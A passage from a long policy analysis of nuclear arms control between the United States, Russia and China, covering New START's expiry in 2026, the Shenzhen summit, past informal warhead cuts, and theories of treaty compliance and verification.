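### The Vienna talks of 2020

In June 2020 the Trump administration invited China to join American and Russian negotiators in Vienna for talks on what should follow New START, which was due to expire the following February. China declined. In July Fu Cong, the head of arms control at the Chinese Foreign Ministry, told reporters that China would gladly take part if the United States cut its arsenal to the size of China's, but that he knew this would not happen.

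Ryabkov, who led the Russian side, declined to press Beijing and said that Britain and France should join any wider talks. The United States and Russia had swapped positions since 2013, with the United States now insisting on a wider negotiation and Russia wanting to extend the existing treaty.

By August, Billingslea had stopped insisting that China join at the start and wanted an agreement with Russia that could include China later. The United States and Russia then failed to agree on a freeze of all warheads, for reasons that had little to do with China. The demand for Chinese participation took up several months of a short negotiation but did not by itself prevent a deal.

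### The American position in February 2026

When New START expired, Trump had not taken up Putin's offer to keep its limits for another year and wanted a new treaty that included China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that an agreement that ignored China's build-up, which he said Russia was supporting, would make the United States and its allies less safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's arms control chief, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China's arsenal had no limits, declarations or controls, and accused China of conducting secret nuclear tests. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, rejected the accusation and urged Washington to accept Russia's offer and resume talks with Moscow.

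Rubio's argument holds for a treaty that would bind the United States for many years while China kept building, but it is much weaker against a one-year extension. The United States gave up limits on a Russian force of about 1,800 deployed warheads because of a Chinese force with a few dozen deployed, and China could not have changed that balance much in a year. Refusing the extension also gave the United States no obvious leverage over China, which lost nothing when the treaty ended.

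### The Shenzhen summit

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific economic summit, and agreed to discuss nuclear risks. It was the first time the leaders of the three countries had met together. The talks would also cover preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The three governments published nearly identical versions of their joint "Declaration toward Peace", which stated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", as Anews' *China, Russia, US say nuclear war cannot be won* (2026) reported. Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, traced the phrase to Ronald Reagan's 1984 State of the Union address.

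The declaration gave no deadline, format or commitment to a treaty, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*. Much of it concerned other subjects, including United Nations reform and fuel supplies. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin acknowledged that it set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said officials from the three countries would stay in contact.

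After talks with Xi and Putin, Trump told Reuters that Xi agreed with him about limiting nuclear weapons, but that it was hard "psychologically" for a country with 4,000 of them to give up half, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says after talks with Xi and Putin* (2026). Publicly, Xi went further and called for all countries to ban and destroy nuclear weapons. City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* reported that he described a world without them as the ultimate goal. China gives up little by endorsing abolition, which would require it to scrap 620 warheads while the United States and Russia scrapped more than 10,000 between them.

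Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, was disappointed. In the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he pointed out that the same three countries had made the statement about nuclear war with Britain and France in 2022, and had gone further by endorsing the goal of disarmament. The five have also held regular talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without a tangible result on arms control. A new dialogue could still produce useful measures, such as advance notice of missile tests, but these would not limit any country's warheads.

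Kimball proposed that all five countries freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers while Russia and the United States negotiate a successor to New START. A freeze would avoid the argument over equal limits, because nobody would have to cut first. But about 200 of China's new silos are still empty, so a freeze would require China to abandon most of what it has been building since 2020, while the United States and Russia kept their existing forces.

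## Did the Ukraine crisis of 2014 end the talks?

The talks had already stalled before the crisis. Obama had offered a one-third cut eight months before Russian troops seized Crimea from Ukraine at the end of February 2014, and the two governments had made no progress on the offer. Russia annexed Crimea in March, the United States and its allies responded with sanctions, and Washington and Moscow never agreed on another nuclear cut.

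### Linkage and compartmentalisation

Linkage means making progress on one issue depend on another. Its opposite, compartmentalisation, means negotiating on one issue despite disputes over others. The United States and the Soviet Union did both during the Cold War.

President Richard Nixon tried linkage first, delaying talks on strategic arms in 1969 in the hope that Moscow would press North Vietnam to make peace. Moscow did not, and the talks began that November anyway. By 1972 the two governments were keeping arms control separate from the war. On 8 May Nixon announced that the United States was mining North Vietnam's harbours, through which the Soviet Union supplied its ally. Soviet leaders considered cancelling his visit to Moscow, but received him two weeks later and signed SALT I on 26 May.

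President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed SALT II in June 1979. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December. In January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote, and it never approved the treaty. The invasion was only part of the cause. Many senators already thought the treaty favoured Moscow, and a dispute over Soviet troops in Cuba had delayed it. Later agreements were still possible during the war. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles while Soviet troops were still fighting in Afghanistan.

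Supporters of linkage argue that a government that breaks one promise may break others, and that signing treaties with an aggressor rewards aggression. Supporters of compartmentalisation reply that limits on a rival's weapons are most useful when relations are bad. China has used linkage too. The Arms Control Association reported that China held one meeting with the United States on nuclear arms control in November 2023, then declined to hold more because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

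### The summit cancelled in August 2013

The White House expected progress on arms control during Obama's planned visit to Putin in Moscow in early September 2013. According to Brookings, its officials hoped the two presidents would agree on principles for negotiating further nuclear cuts and settle the missile defence dispute. They discussed both subjects with Russian officials in June and July, but by July they were hinting that the visit was in doubt.

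The White House called off Obama's planned Moscow summit with Putin on 7 August 2013. The main reason given in its *Statement by the Press Secretary on the President's Travel to Russia* (2013) was a lack of progress over the previous year on missile defence and arms control, trade, global security and human rights. Russia's decision to grant asylum to Edward Snowden, who had leaked secret American surveillance documents, was "also a factor", it said.

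Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov instead blamed the cancellation on Snowden's situation, "which was not created by us at all", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Obama’s Moscow visit is called off, and not just because of Snowden*. Each explanation suited the government that gave it, since the White House blamed Russian inaction and the Kremlin blamed American anger. The timing suggests that Snowden mattered, because Russia had granted him asylum only six days earlier and the White House did not wait for the two countries' foreign and defence ministers to meet on 9 August. But that meeting produced no sign that a summit would have succeeded.

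Brookings reported that by September 2013 Moscow had offered no ideas of its own for reducing nuclear arms. The talks had therefore stalled nearly six months before Russia seized Crimea. They had not formally ended, since American officials were still meeting their Russian counterparts in the hope that Moscow would change its mind.

### What stopped in 2014 and what continued

After Russia annexed Crimea, the United States and NATO cut many of their contacts with Russia, and Russia later ended some joint projects. Neither the United States nor Russia left New START.

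| Activity | After March 2014 |
|---|---|
| US-Russian talks on missile defence | The United States stopped them |
| Joint exercises and most military meetings | The United States and NATO suspended them |
| Joint work to protect nuclear materials in Russia | Russia ended most of it from 2015 |
| New START inspections | Continued until the pandemic in 2020 |
| New START data exchanges | Continued until 2023 |
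| Talks on Iran's nuclear programme | Continued, and led to an agreement in 2015 |

The end of the missile defence talks most directly damaged the prospects for further cuts. In April 2013 Washington had proposed exchanging information on planned interceptors. This was the only specific offer on missile defence that Russia had not rejected, and the two sides stopped discussing it.

Russia considered using New START to apply pressure. In March 2014 an unnamed defence official told Russian news agencies that Moscow might stop admitting American inspectors, but it kept admitting them. It had a good reason to keep the treaty, which still required the United States to remove more than 100 launchers by 2018 and Russia none. Both countries also learned from inspections what satellites could not show, such as how many warheads a missile carried.

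### The dispute over intermediate-range missiles

A second dispute became public in July 2014, when the State Department reported that Russia had violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty by testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. The 1987 treaty banned American and Russian land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whether nuclear or conventional. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles under it by 1991.

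Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, explained the accusation in 2018. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile intended for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. Coats said that Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 km from a mobile one. He said that together the tests gave Russia a missile that could fly a banned distance from a truck. Russia denied this and put the missile's maximum range at 480 km.

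The United States did not publish its flight data, so outsiders could not check the claim. However, the Dutch government said in 2018 that its own intelligence had confirmed the violation, and all of NATO's members endorsed the American finding. Russia made accusations in return:

| Russian accusation | American answer |
|---|---|
| The missile defence launchers in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles | They lacked the equipment and software to do so |
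| Target missiles in American defence tests resembled banned missiles | The treaty allowed such rockets for research |
| Armed drones were a kind of banned cruise missile | Drones return to base, whereas cruise missiles fly one way |

Russia's accusation about the launchers in Romania had some basis, because they were adapted from a type that fires Tomahawks on American ships. In August 2019, sixteen days after the INF Treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a land-based version of that launcher. The Pentagon said the test launcher was different from the one in Romania. The test showed that Russia's worry was technically reasonable, though it did not prove a violation.

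This dispute began before Russia annexed Crimea. American officials had raised the tests with Russia in 2013 and told NATO allies about them in January 2014. Russia was already unhappy with the treaty in 2007, when Putin complained that it bound only two countries while others, several of them near Russia, were building the missiles it banned. The United States and Russia invited all other countries to join that year, but none did.

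President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. He cited Russia's violation of the treaty and China, which was not bound by it and had built many missiles of the banned ranges. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

The dispute made another strategic treaty less likely. Senators who believed Russia was cheating on one agreement had a strong reason to vote against the next. Intermediate-range missiles also made strategic limits less valuable to both countries. Russia could strike Europe with them without using any strategic warheads, and American ones based in Europe could reach Russian command posts in minutes.

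### The dialogue of 2021 and 2022

In 2021 the two countries again kept arms control separate from their other disputes. They extended New START in February, seven years after Russia annexed Crimea, and in June Putin and President Joe Biden agreed to open the Strategic Stability Dialogue. Officials met in July and September and set up two working groups, one on the principles of future arms control and the other on weapons and actions with strategic effects. The second group's remit was broad enough for Russia to raise missile defence and conventional weapons.

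In December 2021, with Russian troops massing near Ukraine, Moscow published draft treaties with the United States and NATO. *Russia, United States Agree to Continue Trilateral Format Negotiations* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, lists the three main demands: that NATO stop expanding, that no one place weapons threatening Russia near its borders, and that NATO return its forces to their 1997 positions. Officials discussed the drafts at the third meeting of the dialogue, in January 2022.

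The American reply that month offered talks on intermediate-range missiles. It also offered to let Russia confirm that there were no Tomahawks at the missile defence sites in Romania and Poland if Russia opened two of its own missile bases. This answered a complaint Moscow had made for years. Russia was now the side linking the issues. It replied on 17 February that its proposals were a package and accused Washington of picking out the parts it found convenient. A week later Russia invaded Ukraine, and Washington broke off the dialogue.

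### The suspension of New START in 2023

Inspections had not resumed after the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors, arguing that sanctions on flights and visas would prevent its own inspectors from reaching the United States. That November it postponed a meeting of the treaty's consultative commission, where the two sides could have dealt with the complaint. In January 2023 the United States declared that Russia was not complying with the treaty.

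Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START on 21 February 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, he said Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies declared that their goal was Russia's defeat. He also accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases, which Ukrainian drones had struck in December 2022, and revived the old demand about British and French warheads. Russia said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits.

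Inspections probably posed little military danger to Russia. Satellites already showed where the bombers were, and the treaty barred the United States from passing inspection data to Ukraine. But Putin would have had trouble explaining to Russians why American officers were visiting bases under attack by Ukraine, which the United States was arming.

In June 2023 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, proposed talks on nuclear limits without preconditions and without waiting to resolve other disputes. Lavrov rejected the proposal in January 2024. He objected to separating nuclear arms from the wider conflict and said that talks would be possible only after the West changed its policy towards Russia. Washington had shelved SALT II, which Carter had already signed, after the invasion of Afghanistan, and had stopped the missile defence talks after Crimea. In 2024 Moscow refused to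 negotiate because of American support for Ukraine.

Russia did not apply this condition consistently. When Putin offered in September 2025 to keep New START's limits for another year, he did not ask the United States to stop arming Ukraine in return. He seems to have been willing to drop the condition for a measure that required no inspections or new cuts.

### Nuclear arms and the Ukraine peace talks

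American negotiators briefly included nuclear arms control in a plan to end the war in Ukraine. Point 17 of the plan, published in Axios' *Trump's full 28-point Ukraine-Russia peace plan* (2025), would have committed the United States and Russia to extending their nuclear arms control treaties, "including the START I Treaty". START I had expired in 2009, so the drafters presumably meant New START. American and Ukrainian negotiators agreed on a 20-point version a month later, described in The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Reveals New 20-Point Plan to End Ukraine War* (2025), which no longer contained the clause. Ukraine had never been a party to New START, so it had little reason to include the clause in its own peace agreement.

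According to the online magazine Responsible Statecraft, American officials had hoped to wait for a peace deal in Ukraine before taking up strategic issues. But in February 2026 Trump's envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, discussed New START with Russian officials on the sidelines of the Ukraine talks in Abu Dhabi. Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026) reported a draft plan to observe the treaty's terms for at least six months while the two sides negotiated a replacement. The State Department's arms control officials took no active part.

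The Kremlin confirmed an "understanding", but Trump publicly called New START "badly negotiated" and said he wanted a new treaty. A State Department official later said he knew of no such arrangement, according to *No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ With Russia on Maintaining New START Limits*. Axios attributed the White House's doubts about an extension mainly to China. The war does not seem to have been the obstacle, since the peace talks had brought the negotiators together. At Abu Dhabi, Washington and Moscow also restored a channel between their senior military officers that they had suspended in 2021.

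Russia then returned to linkage. In June 2026 Ryabkov said that a full strategic dialogue required, among other things, a change in American policy towards Russia, according to the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026). Sputnik's *Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Says No Dialogue With US on Strategic Stability* (2026) reported that in September he again made it depend on whether Washington recognised the need to improve relations. He said contacts over Ukraine would continue. The two governments were therefore discussing the war, their worst dispute, but not nuclear limits.

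On 12 November Putin reminded Witkoff and Kushner of his 2021 draft treaties, and Ushakov said that Moscow intended to add to them. If Russia makes nuclear cuts depend on those drafts, it will be asking for much more than in 2013, including that NATO withdraw its forces from the sixteen countries that have joined since 1997. The day after the Shenzhen summit, Ryabkov told RIA Novosti that the leaders' meeting might be a starting point but that there were no grounds to expect formal nuclear talks, either with Washington alone or with China as well. He also said there was no agreement on another round of Ukraine talks with the United States and Kyiv, according to Sputnik's *No Understanding on New Round of Trilateral Ukraine Talks* (2026).

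### What 2014 changed

Russia's seizure of Crimea made the stall much harder to end, though it did not cause it. The Brookings analysts had expected Moscow to refuse at first, and when Russian troops arrived in Crimea, Obama still had almost three years in office. He could have used that time to try a different trade, such as fewer American launchers for fewer Russian warheads. But after March 2014 he had no summit at which to propose one and no accompanying talks on missile defence.

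Obama had also lost any realistic chance of winning two-thirds of the Senate for a new treaty. New START had passed with only a few votes to spare, when relations were much better. By annexing Crimea, Russia broke the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which it had promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. This gave senators reason to doubt that Russia would keep a new treaty.

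Even without the annexation of Crimea, a new treaty would have been unlikely, because Russia wanted limits on missile defence and the Senate had ruled those out in 2010. The invasion of 2022 did more damage than the annexation. The two countries continued to inspect each other's missiles after 2014, but after 2023 they had no working inspections or regular talks on strategic arms. In 2021 they could still agree to extend New START, though the extension required neither country to remove a warhead and Biden did not need the Senate's approval for it.

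## Could both sides have cut without a treaty?

A US president needs Senate approval for a treaty but not to take warheads out of service. Washington and Moscow had already made large cuts through public announcements, without signing an agreement. The biggest came in 1991 and 1992, when three presidents promised to withdraw or destroy most of their tactical nuclear weapons.

### The pledges of 1991 and 1992

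On 27 September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and all its warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Boris Yeltsin, who led Russia after the Soviet Union broke up, confirmed and extended Gorbachev's promises in January 1992. By comparison, START I had taken nine years to negotiate.

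| Tactical weapons | American pledge | Soviet and Russian pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and short-range ground-launched missiles | Destroy all warheads | Destroy all warheads |
| Nuclear mines | None left to give up | Destroy all |
| Weapons on surface ships and attack submarines | Remove all, destroy many | Remove all, destroy a third |
| Air-defence missiles | None left to give up | Destroy half the warheads |
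| Bombs for tactical aircraft | Cut by about half in Europe, by NATO decision | Destroy half |

Both countries also took their strategic bombers off alert. Gorbachev promised to cut to 5,000 strategic warheads, 1,000 fewer than START I allowed, but the Soviet Union dissolved before he could make the cut.

The United States finished bringing its ground and naval weapons home by July 1992. Its stockpile fell from about 19,000 warheads in 1991 to about 13,700 in 1992, partly because of these pledges. Russia moved the Soviet tactical weapons out of the other former republics by mid-1992, and its officials later said they had nearly finished the promised destruction.

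Nobody outside Russia could confirm this, because the pledges included no inspections or exchange of figures and outside estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 differed by several thousand warheads. American officials later complained that Russia had not done everything it promised, and analysts believe it still has nuclear warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles. Even so, Russia's tactical arsenal is now a small fraction of the Soviet one.

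The pledges worked partly because each side wanted to get rid of these weapons anyway. After German reunification, the American short-range missiles in Europe could hit little except Germany and its newly friendly neighbours. A failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 had raised the danger that the Soviet government would lose control of warheads scattered across fifteen republics. Bush would have gained from his cuts even if Gorbachev had not reciprocated, so he took little risk in going first.

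### Bush and Putin in 2001

The pledges of 1991 mostly concerned tactical weapons. George W. Bush took the same approach to strategic warheads in November 2001, when he told Putin that the United States would cut to between 1,700 and 2,200 over ten years, whatever Russia did. Putin said that Russia would respond in kind, but he wanted the numbers in a binding document. Six months later the two presidents put them in the Moscow Treaty.

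The cuts that the United States and Russia agreed in 2002 are the closest precedent for the cut Obama proposed in 2013. Relations were unusually good after the 11 September attacks. START I's inspections continued until 2009, so each government could check much of what the other was doing. Bush was also willing to cut unilaterally, and signed the 2002 treaty as a concession to Moscow, which has usually wanted nuclear limits to be legally binding.

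### Proposals after New START

In November 2012 the International Security Advisory Board, outside experts who advise the State Department, suggested using this method again. The United States could tell Russia it was ready to go below New START's limits as a matter of policy if Russia did the same. The board thought this would be quicker than a treaty and would give Russia less reason to build a new heavy missile. The Global Zero commission had also listed matching presidential orders as one way to reach its goal of 900 warheads, along with a treaty and cuts by the United States alone.

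New START would have solved much of the verification problem for voluntary cuts. If both presidents had promised in 2013 to go down to 1,100 deployed warheads, each side could have verified the lower level through the treaty's data exchanges and inspections until the treaty expired.

Some wanted the United States to go further and cut alone. After the Berlin speech, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called Obama's offer "somewhat underwhelming", mainly because he had tied it to negotiations with Russia. According to the article, Obama said in the speech that the United States could keep its deterrent "while reducing" its deployed strategic weapons by up to a third, but the wording in the fact sheet was "while safely pursuing" such a reduction. The change suggested that the cut depended on Russia.

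The United States could have begun cutting alone with little military risk. In March 2013 it had 174 more deployed warheads than Russia, so it could have removed that many and still been level. A cut to 1,033 would have left Russia 447 ahead. By the Pentagon's 2012 reasoning, that gap was militarily tolerable, but Washington would have given up reductions that it might have traded for limits on Russian tactical weapons. Russia had shown no interest in such a trade, so Washington would have lost less than it seemed.

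### What Congress allowed

The Arms Control and Disarmament Act bars any action that would "obligate" the United States to reduce its forces in a militarily significant way, unless a treaty or a new law authorises it. A binding promise to match Russian cuts would probably fall under this rule. A president who announced cuts as a policy, as both Bushes did, would not obligate the country, since he or a successor could change the policy the next day. This gap in the law made informal cuts possible, but critics thought such cuts were worth little because they could be reversed so easily.

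Many Republicans saw cutting without a treaty as a way to avoid the Senate. House Republicans tried repeatedly to withhold money for cuts below New START's limits unless a treaty or an act of Congress required them. Congress also protected land-based missiles. It blocked money for the environmental study the Air Force would have needed before closing any silos, and it now requires at least 400 deployed land-based missiles.

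This minimum limits which warheads a president can cut. If the total fell to 1,033 warheads, with 400 on land-based missiles and about 60 counted for bombers, about 570 would remain for submarines, which now carry about 970. The United States would be removing warheads from the weapons most likely to survive an attack and keeping the ones in silos whose positions Russia knows.

### The warheads that Obama retired

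Obama never went below New START's limits on deployed weapons, but he shrank the reserve. In January 2017 Vice President Joe Biden announced that the United States had retired 553 warheads from its stockpile in the year to September 2016, leaving 4,018. The administration did not ask Russia to match the cut.

There is no sign that Russia cut its stockpile without a treaty. Outside estimates put its military stockpile at about 4,500 warheads in 2013 and 4,400 in 2026, a difference within their margin of error. American cuts slowed after 2017. The official US count was 3,748 warheads in September 2023, only 270 fewer than seven years earlier (Kristensen et al.).

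The world's total number of nuclear warheads still falls each year, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads their armed forces had already retired. Kristensen and Korda expect that new warheads may soon enter stockpiles faster than the two countries dismantle retired ones.

### Keeping limits that nobody could check

When Russia suspended New START in February 2023, the treaty's limits became voluntary in practice. Russia promised to respect them but stopped supplying the information Washington needed to check. *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* (Isachenkov, 2023) reported that, according to a senior Russian diplomat, this included notices of missile tests, though Moscow then said it would keep giving notice of launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States stopped publishing its own totals after May 2023.

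The two countries lost a lot of information. Under the treaty they had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications, according to Kristensen and colleagues. American intelligence agencies still had satellites, but these could not show how many warheads each missile carried.

In its January 2025 compliance report, quoted by Kristensen and colleagues, the State Department could still say "with high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above New START's limits in 2024. But it could not say whether Russia had complied, and it found that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number for parts of that year. A few extra warheads would have made no military difference, but the finding gave American critics of the treaty something to cite.

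Outside analysts cannot settle the question either. They used to estimate how many warheads each type of missile carried from Russia's declared totals. Since the declarations stopped, they have relied partly on the assumption that Russia kept its promise to stay within the limit. For example, they count five warheads on each SS-18, a heavy missile that can carry ten, because five fits the limit. These estimates therefore cannot be evidence that Russia stayed within it.

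### How New START expired

The United States and Russia had already used New START's only extension. On 22 September 2025, Putin offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for one year after it ended, if the United States did too. Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me", but apparently gave Moscow no reply before the treaty ended, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

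Supporters of the offer thought it would buy time. Hürriyet Daily News' *US urges three-way Russia, China nuclear deal, after treaty ends* reported that a group of former arms control officials from several countries urged both governments, on the day the treaty expired, to keep observing its limits as a first step. Schneider's *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (2026) defended Trump's refusal. Putin had not offered to restore inspections, and Trump said Russia was already "grossly" violating the treaty.

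Schneider's side has a point about verification, since an unverified limit constrains the two countries unequally. Congress, government auditors and the press would probably expose a large American build-up, whereas Russia has cut off several of the public websites that analysts used. But refusing the offer did not restore inspections, and it left Washington with the same poor view of Russian forces and a weaker Russian promise. Accepting would have carried little risk, because the United States could have ended its restraint at any time if it found Russia cheating.

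The days around the expiry produced a series of contradictory statements:

- **4 February 2026:** Russia said that it no longer considered itself bound by any limit on warheads.
- **5 February:** The treaty expired. Trump called for a new one. Asked whether the two countries had agreed to keep the old terms while they negotiated, the White House spokeswoman, Karoline Leavitt, said "Not to my knowledge."
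- **6 February:** Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, responded to the report that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed observing the limits for six months. He found it "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere", the Los Angeles Times reported.
- **12 February:** Lavrov said that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?*.

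Peskov wanted a formal arrangement, but the treaty could no longer be formally extended, so the two governments would have had to write a new document. Six days later, Lavrov offered roughly the informal arrangement that Peskov had found hard to imagine. Washington never made a matching promise. Christopher Yeaw, a State Department official, rejected the Russian offer and called New START a "bad deal". Thomas DiNanno, the department's arms control chief, welcomed the end of "U.S. unilateral restraint", although Russia had apparently kept close to the limits as well.

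No talks followed. In August, six months after the expiry, Kommersant reported that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals. On 1 October Putin said that Russia was ready to return to negotiations but had received no answer to its earlier proposals. Later that month TASS reported Ryabkov as saying that the two countries' only contacts on arms control were occasional meetings at international events. After the Shenzhen summit in November, he told Interfax that even talks on nuclear risks would have to cover every factor affecting strategic stability, the position Russia took in 2013.

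### What has each side deployed since February 2026?

Neither government has published a count of its deployed warheads since the treaty expired. The best outside estimates are 1,670 strategic warheads for the United States and 1,796 for Russia, but they date from about the time of the expiry and don't cover the rest of the year. The United States has three main ways to deploy more warheads without building new missiles or aircraft.

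| American option | What it could add | Public evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Reopen four missile tubes on each of 14 submarines | 56 missiles, with about 220 to 280 warheads at the usual load | One news report of a start on some submarines |
| Put more warheads on silo missiles | Up to 400 warheads | One flight test with more than one unarmed re-entry vehicle |
| Convert 30 conventional B-52s back to nuclear use | 30 bombers | Congress authorised it; the Air Force had not confirmed it by February |

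The strongest evidence of an increase concerns the submarines. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported five days after the expiry that the Navy had begun loading more missiles onto some of them. The article summarised reporting by *The New York Times* and gave no numbers. The report is plausible because the Navy had closed the missile tubes only to meet New START's limits. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2026) thought the closures were easy to reverse. They also expected submarines to leave port with more warheads, which Russia would have no way to see.

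The submarines also show how hard it is to tell whether a country is still observing an informal limit. With 20 tubes on each submarine, the United States has about 795 launchers, just under the treaty limit of 800. Reopening the tubes on two submarines would put it over. But in March 2023 it declared only 1,419 deployed warheads, so with the usual number of warheads per missile, it could reopen the tubes on seven submarines and stay under the warhead limit of 1,550. Russia would have to decide whether the United States was still respecting New START if it exceeded the launcher limit but not the warhead limit.

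The evidence on silo missiles is weaker. On 3 March 2026, the Air Force tested a Minuteman III with multiple re-entry vehicles, the shells that carry warheads, according to Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says*. The Air Force plans such tests long in advance and ran them occasionally while the treaty was in force. The test confirmed that it could add warheads to missiles in silos, which was not in doubt.

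Russian officials said after the expiry that they would keep to all three central limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. No public evidence shows a large Russian upload. In July, according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026), Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, blamed the treaty's end on American readiness to upload reserve warheads. That is a milder charge than accusing Washington of a large upload. Russia also has practical reasons to wait. Its new heavy missile, the Sarmat, is more than eight years late, and its flight in May 2026 was its first known success in four years.

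### Holding a level and lowering one

Both countries seem to have kept to the voluntary limits fairly well from 2023 until the treaty expired, mostly because doing so was easy. The Federation of American Scientists explained that both had planned their new missiles, submarines and bombers on the assumption that neither would exceed New START's levels. Staying at 1,550 deployed warheads therefore meant carrying on with existing plans. Each side also had hundreds of stored warheads it could deploy if the other exceeded the limit.

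One side has to cut first and then find out whether the other has followed. In 2013, New START inspectors could have checked. Since 2023, each side would have had to take the other's word for a mutual cut from 1,550 to 1,033 deployed strategic warheads, because satellites can't distinguish an SS-18 carrying five warheads from one carrying three. Governments that trusted each other might have accepted that, as Bush and Gorbachev did for weapons that neither much wanted. But no American or Russian president has informally cut deployed strategic warheads below a treaty's limits while relations were getting worse. Obama came closest, but he cut stored warheads and got nothing visible in return.

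Without a treaty, closing silos and scrapping submarines would be among the easier cuts to check, because satellites can see both. The United States could have reduced its lead in launchers this way, beyond the removals New START required. But Congress protected the silos, and the Air Force still keeps 50 empty ones ready for use.

Informal cuts are also easy to undo. The United States retired its last nuclear cruise missiles for attack submarines in the early 2010s, two decades after Bush's pledge removed them from the boats. It is now developing a new one to enter service in the early 2030s. Putin's one-year offer would have run until February 2027, and Russia is due to consider that year whether to keep observing New START's limits. By then Washington will have gone more than four years without an official count from Russia.

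## What stops a series of negotiated cuts?

Missile defence, conventional weapons, other countries' arsenals and the war in Ukraine all obstructed a lower limit after New START, and their effects are hard to separate by studying one treaty. Political scientists have studied more generally why countries agree to mild limits and then refuse stricter ones. One theory is that cheating is hard to punish, and another is that inspections are dangerous.

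### Deeper cuts need stronger enforcement

In the early 1990s a group of scholars observed that countries mostly keep their treaties, even though other governments rarely punish violations. They attributed the violations to vague wording, weak administration and unexpected social or economic change, and recommended consultation and technical help over punishment.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, replied that governments choose which treaties to sign. They compared this with a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music. They defined a treaty's depth as how far it requires countries to depart from what they would have done without it. Their argument has four steps:

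- Each country gains if all of them comply, but gains more in the short run if it cheats while the others comply.
- As a treaty becomes deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of complying.
- A country will comply only if the punishment for cheating would cost it at least as much as it gained.
- A deeper treaty therefore needs a harsher or longer punishment, and some treaties are too deep for any available punishment to protect.

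In one example, two countries each charge tariffs of 100 percent and agree to lower them. If one cheats, the other raises its own tariff for a number of rounds. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent survives if the punishment lasts two rounds, but no cut deeper than about 37 percent survives even if the punishment lasts forever. These figures depend on payoffs chosen for the example, but the limit exists because deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the benefit of cooperating.

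Arms control partly fits this pattern. SALT II had no provisions for punishment and was shallow, since it would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. START I made large cuts without such provisions, but Downs and colleagues hesitated to count it against their theory because the Soviet Union collapsed soon after signing it. Trade fits better, because when governments agreed to stricter trade rules in the 1990s, they also made rulings much harder to block. The accused country could previously veto a ruling, but under the World Trade Organization a ruling stands unless every member rejects it.

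New START was a shallow treaty for Russia, which was already under its ceilings. Obama's proposal would have required Russia to remove hundreds of warheads. The theory correctly predicts more difficulty with the deeper cut, but it attributes the difficulty to cheating. Both countries could already punish cheating by putting stored warheads back on their missiles, and in 2013 Russian officials complained mainly about weapons that New START did not limit. The theory therefore better explains why a shallow treaty was easy to keep than why Moscow refused a deeper one.

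### Inspections can expose too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals rarely agree to limit weapons when both could save money by keeping a similar balance of power with fewer of them. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain this, because a country can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors look wherever they like. Countries are reluctant to allow that because the inspectors would also see other things.

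In their model, one country might build weapons and the other might monitor it. An agreement has to meet two requirements:

- **Transparency.** The chance of detecting a violation must be high enough to deter one. The necessary chance rises with the speed at which the country could build weapons and the advantage it would gain. A limit of zero nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance much more.
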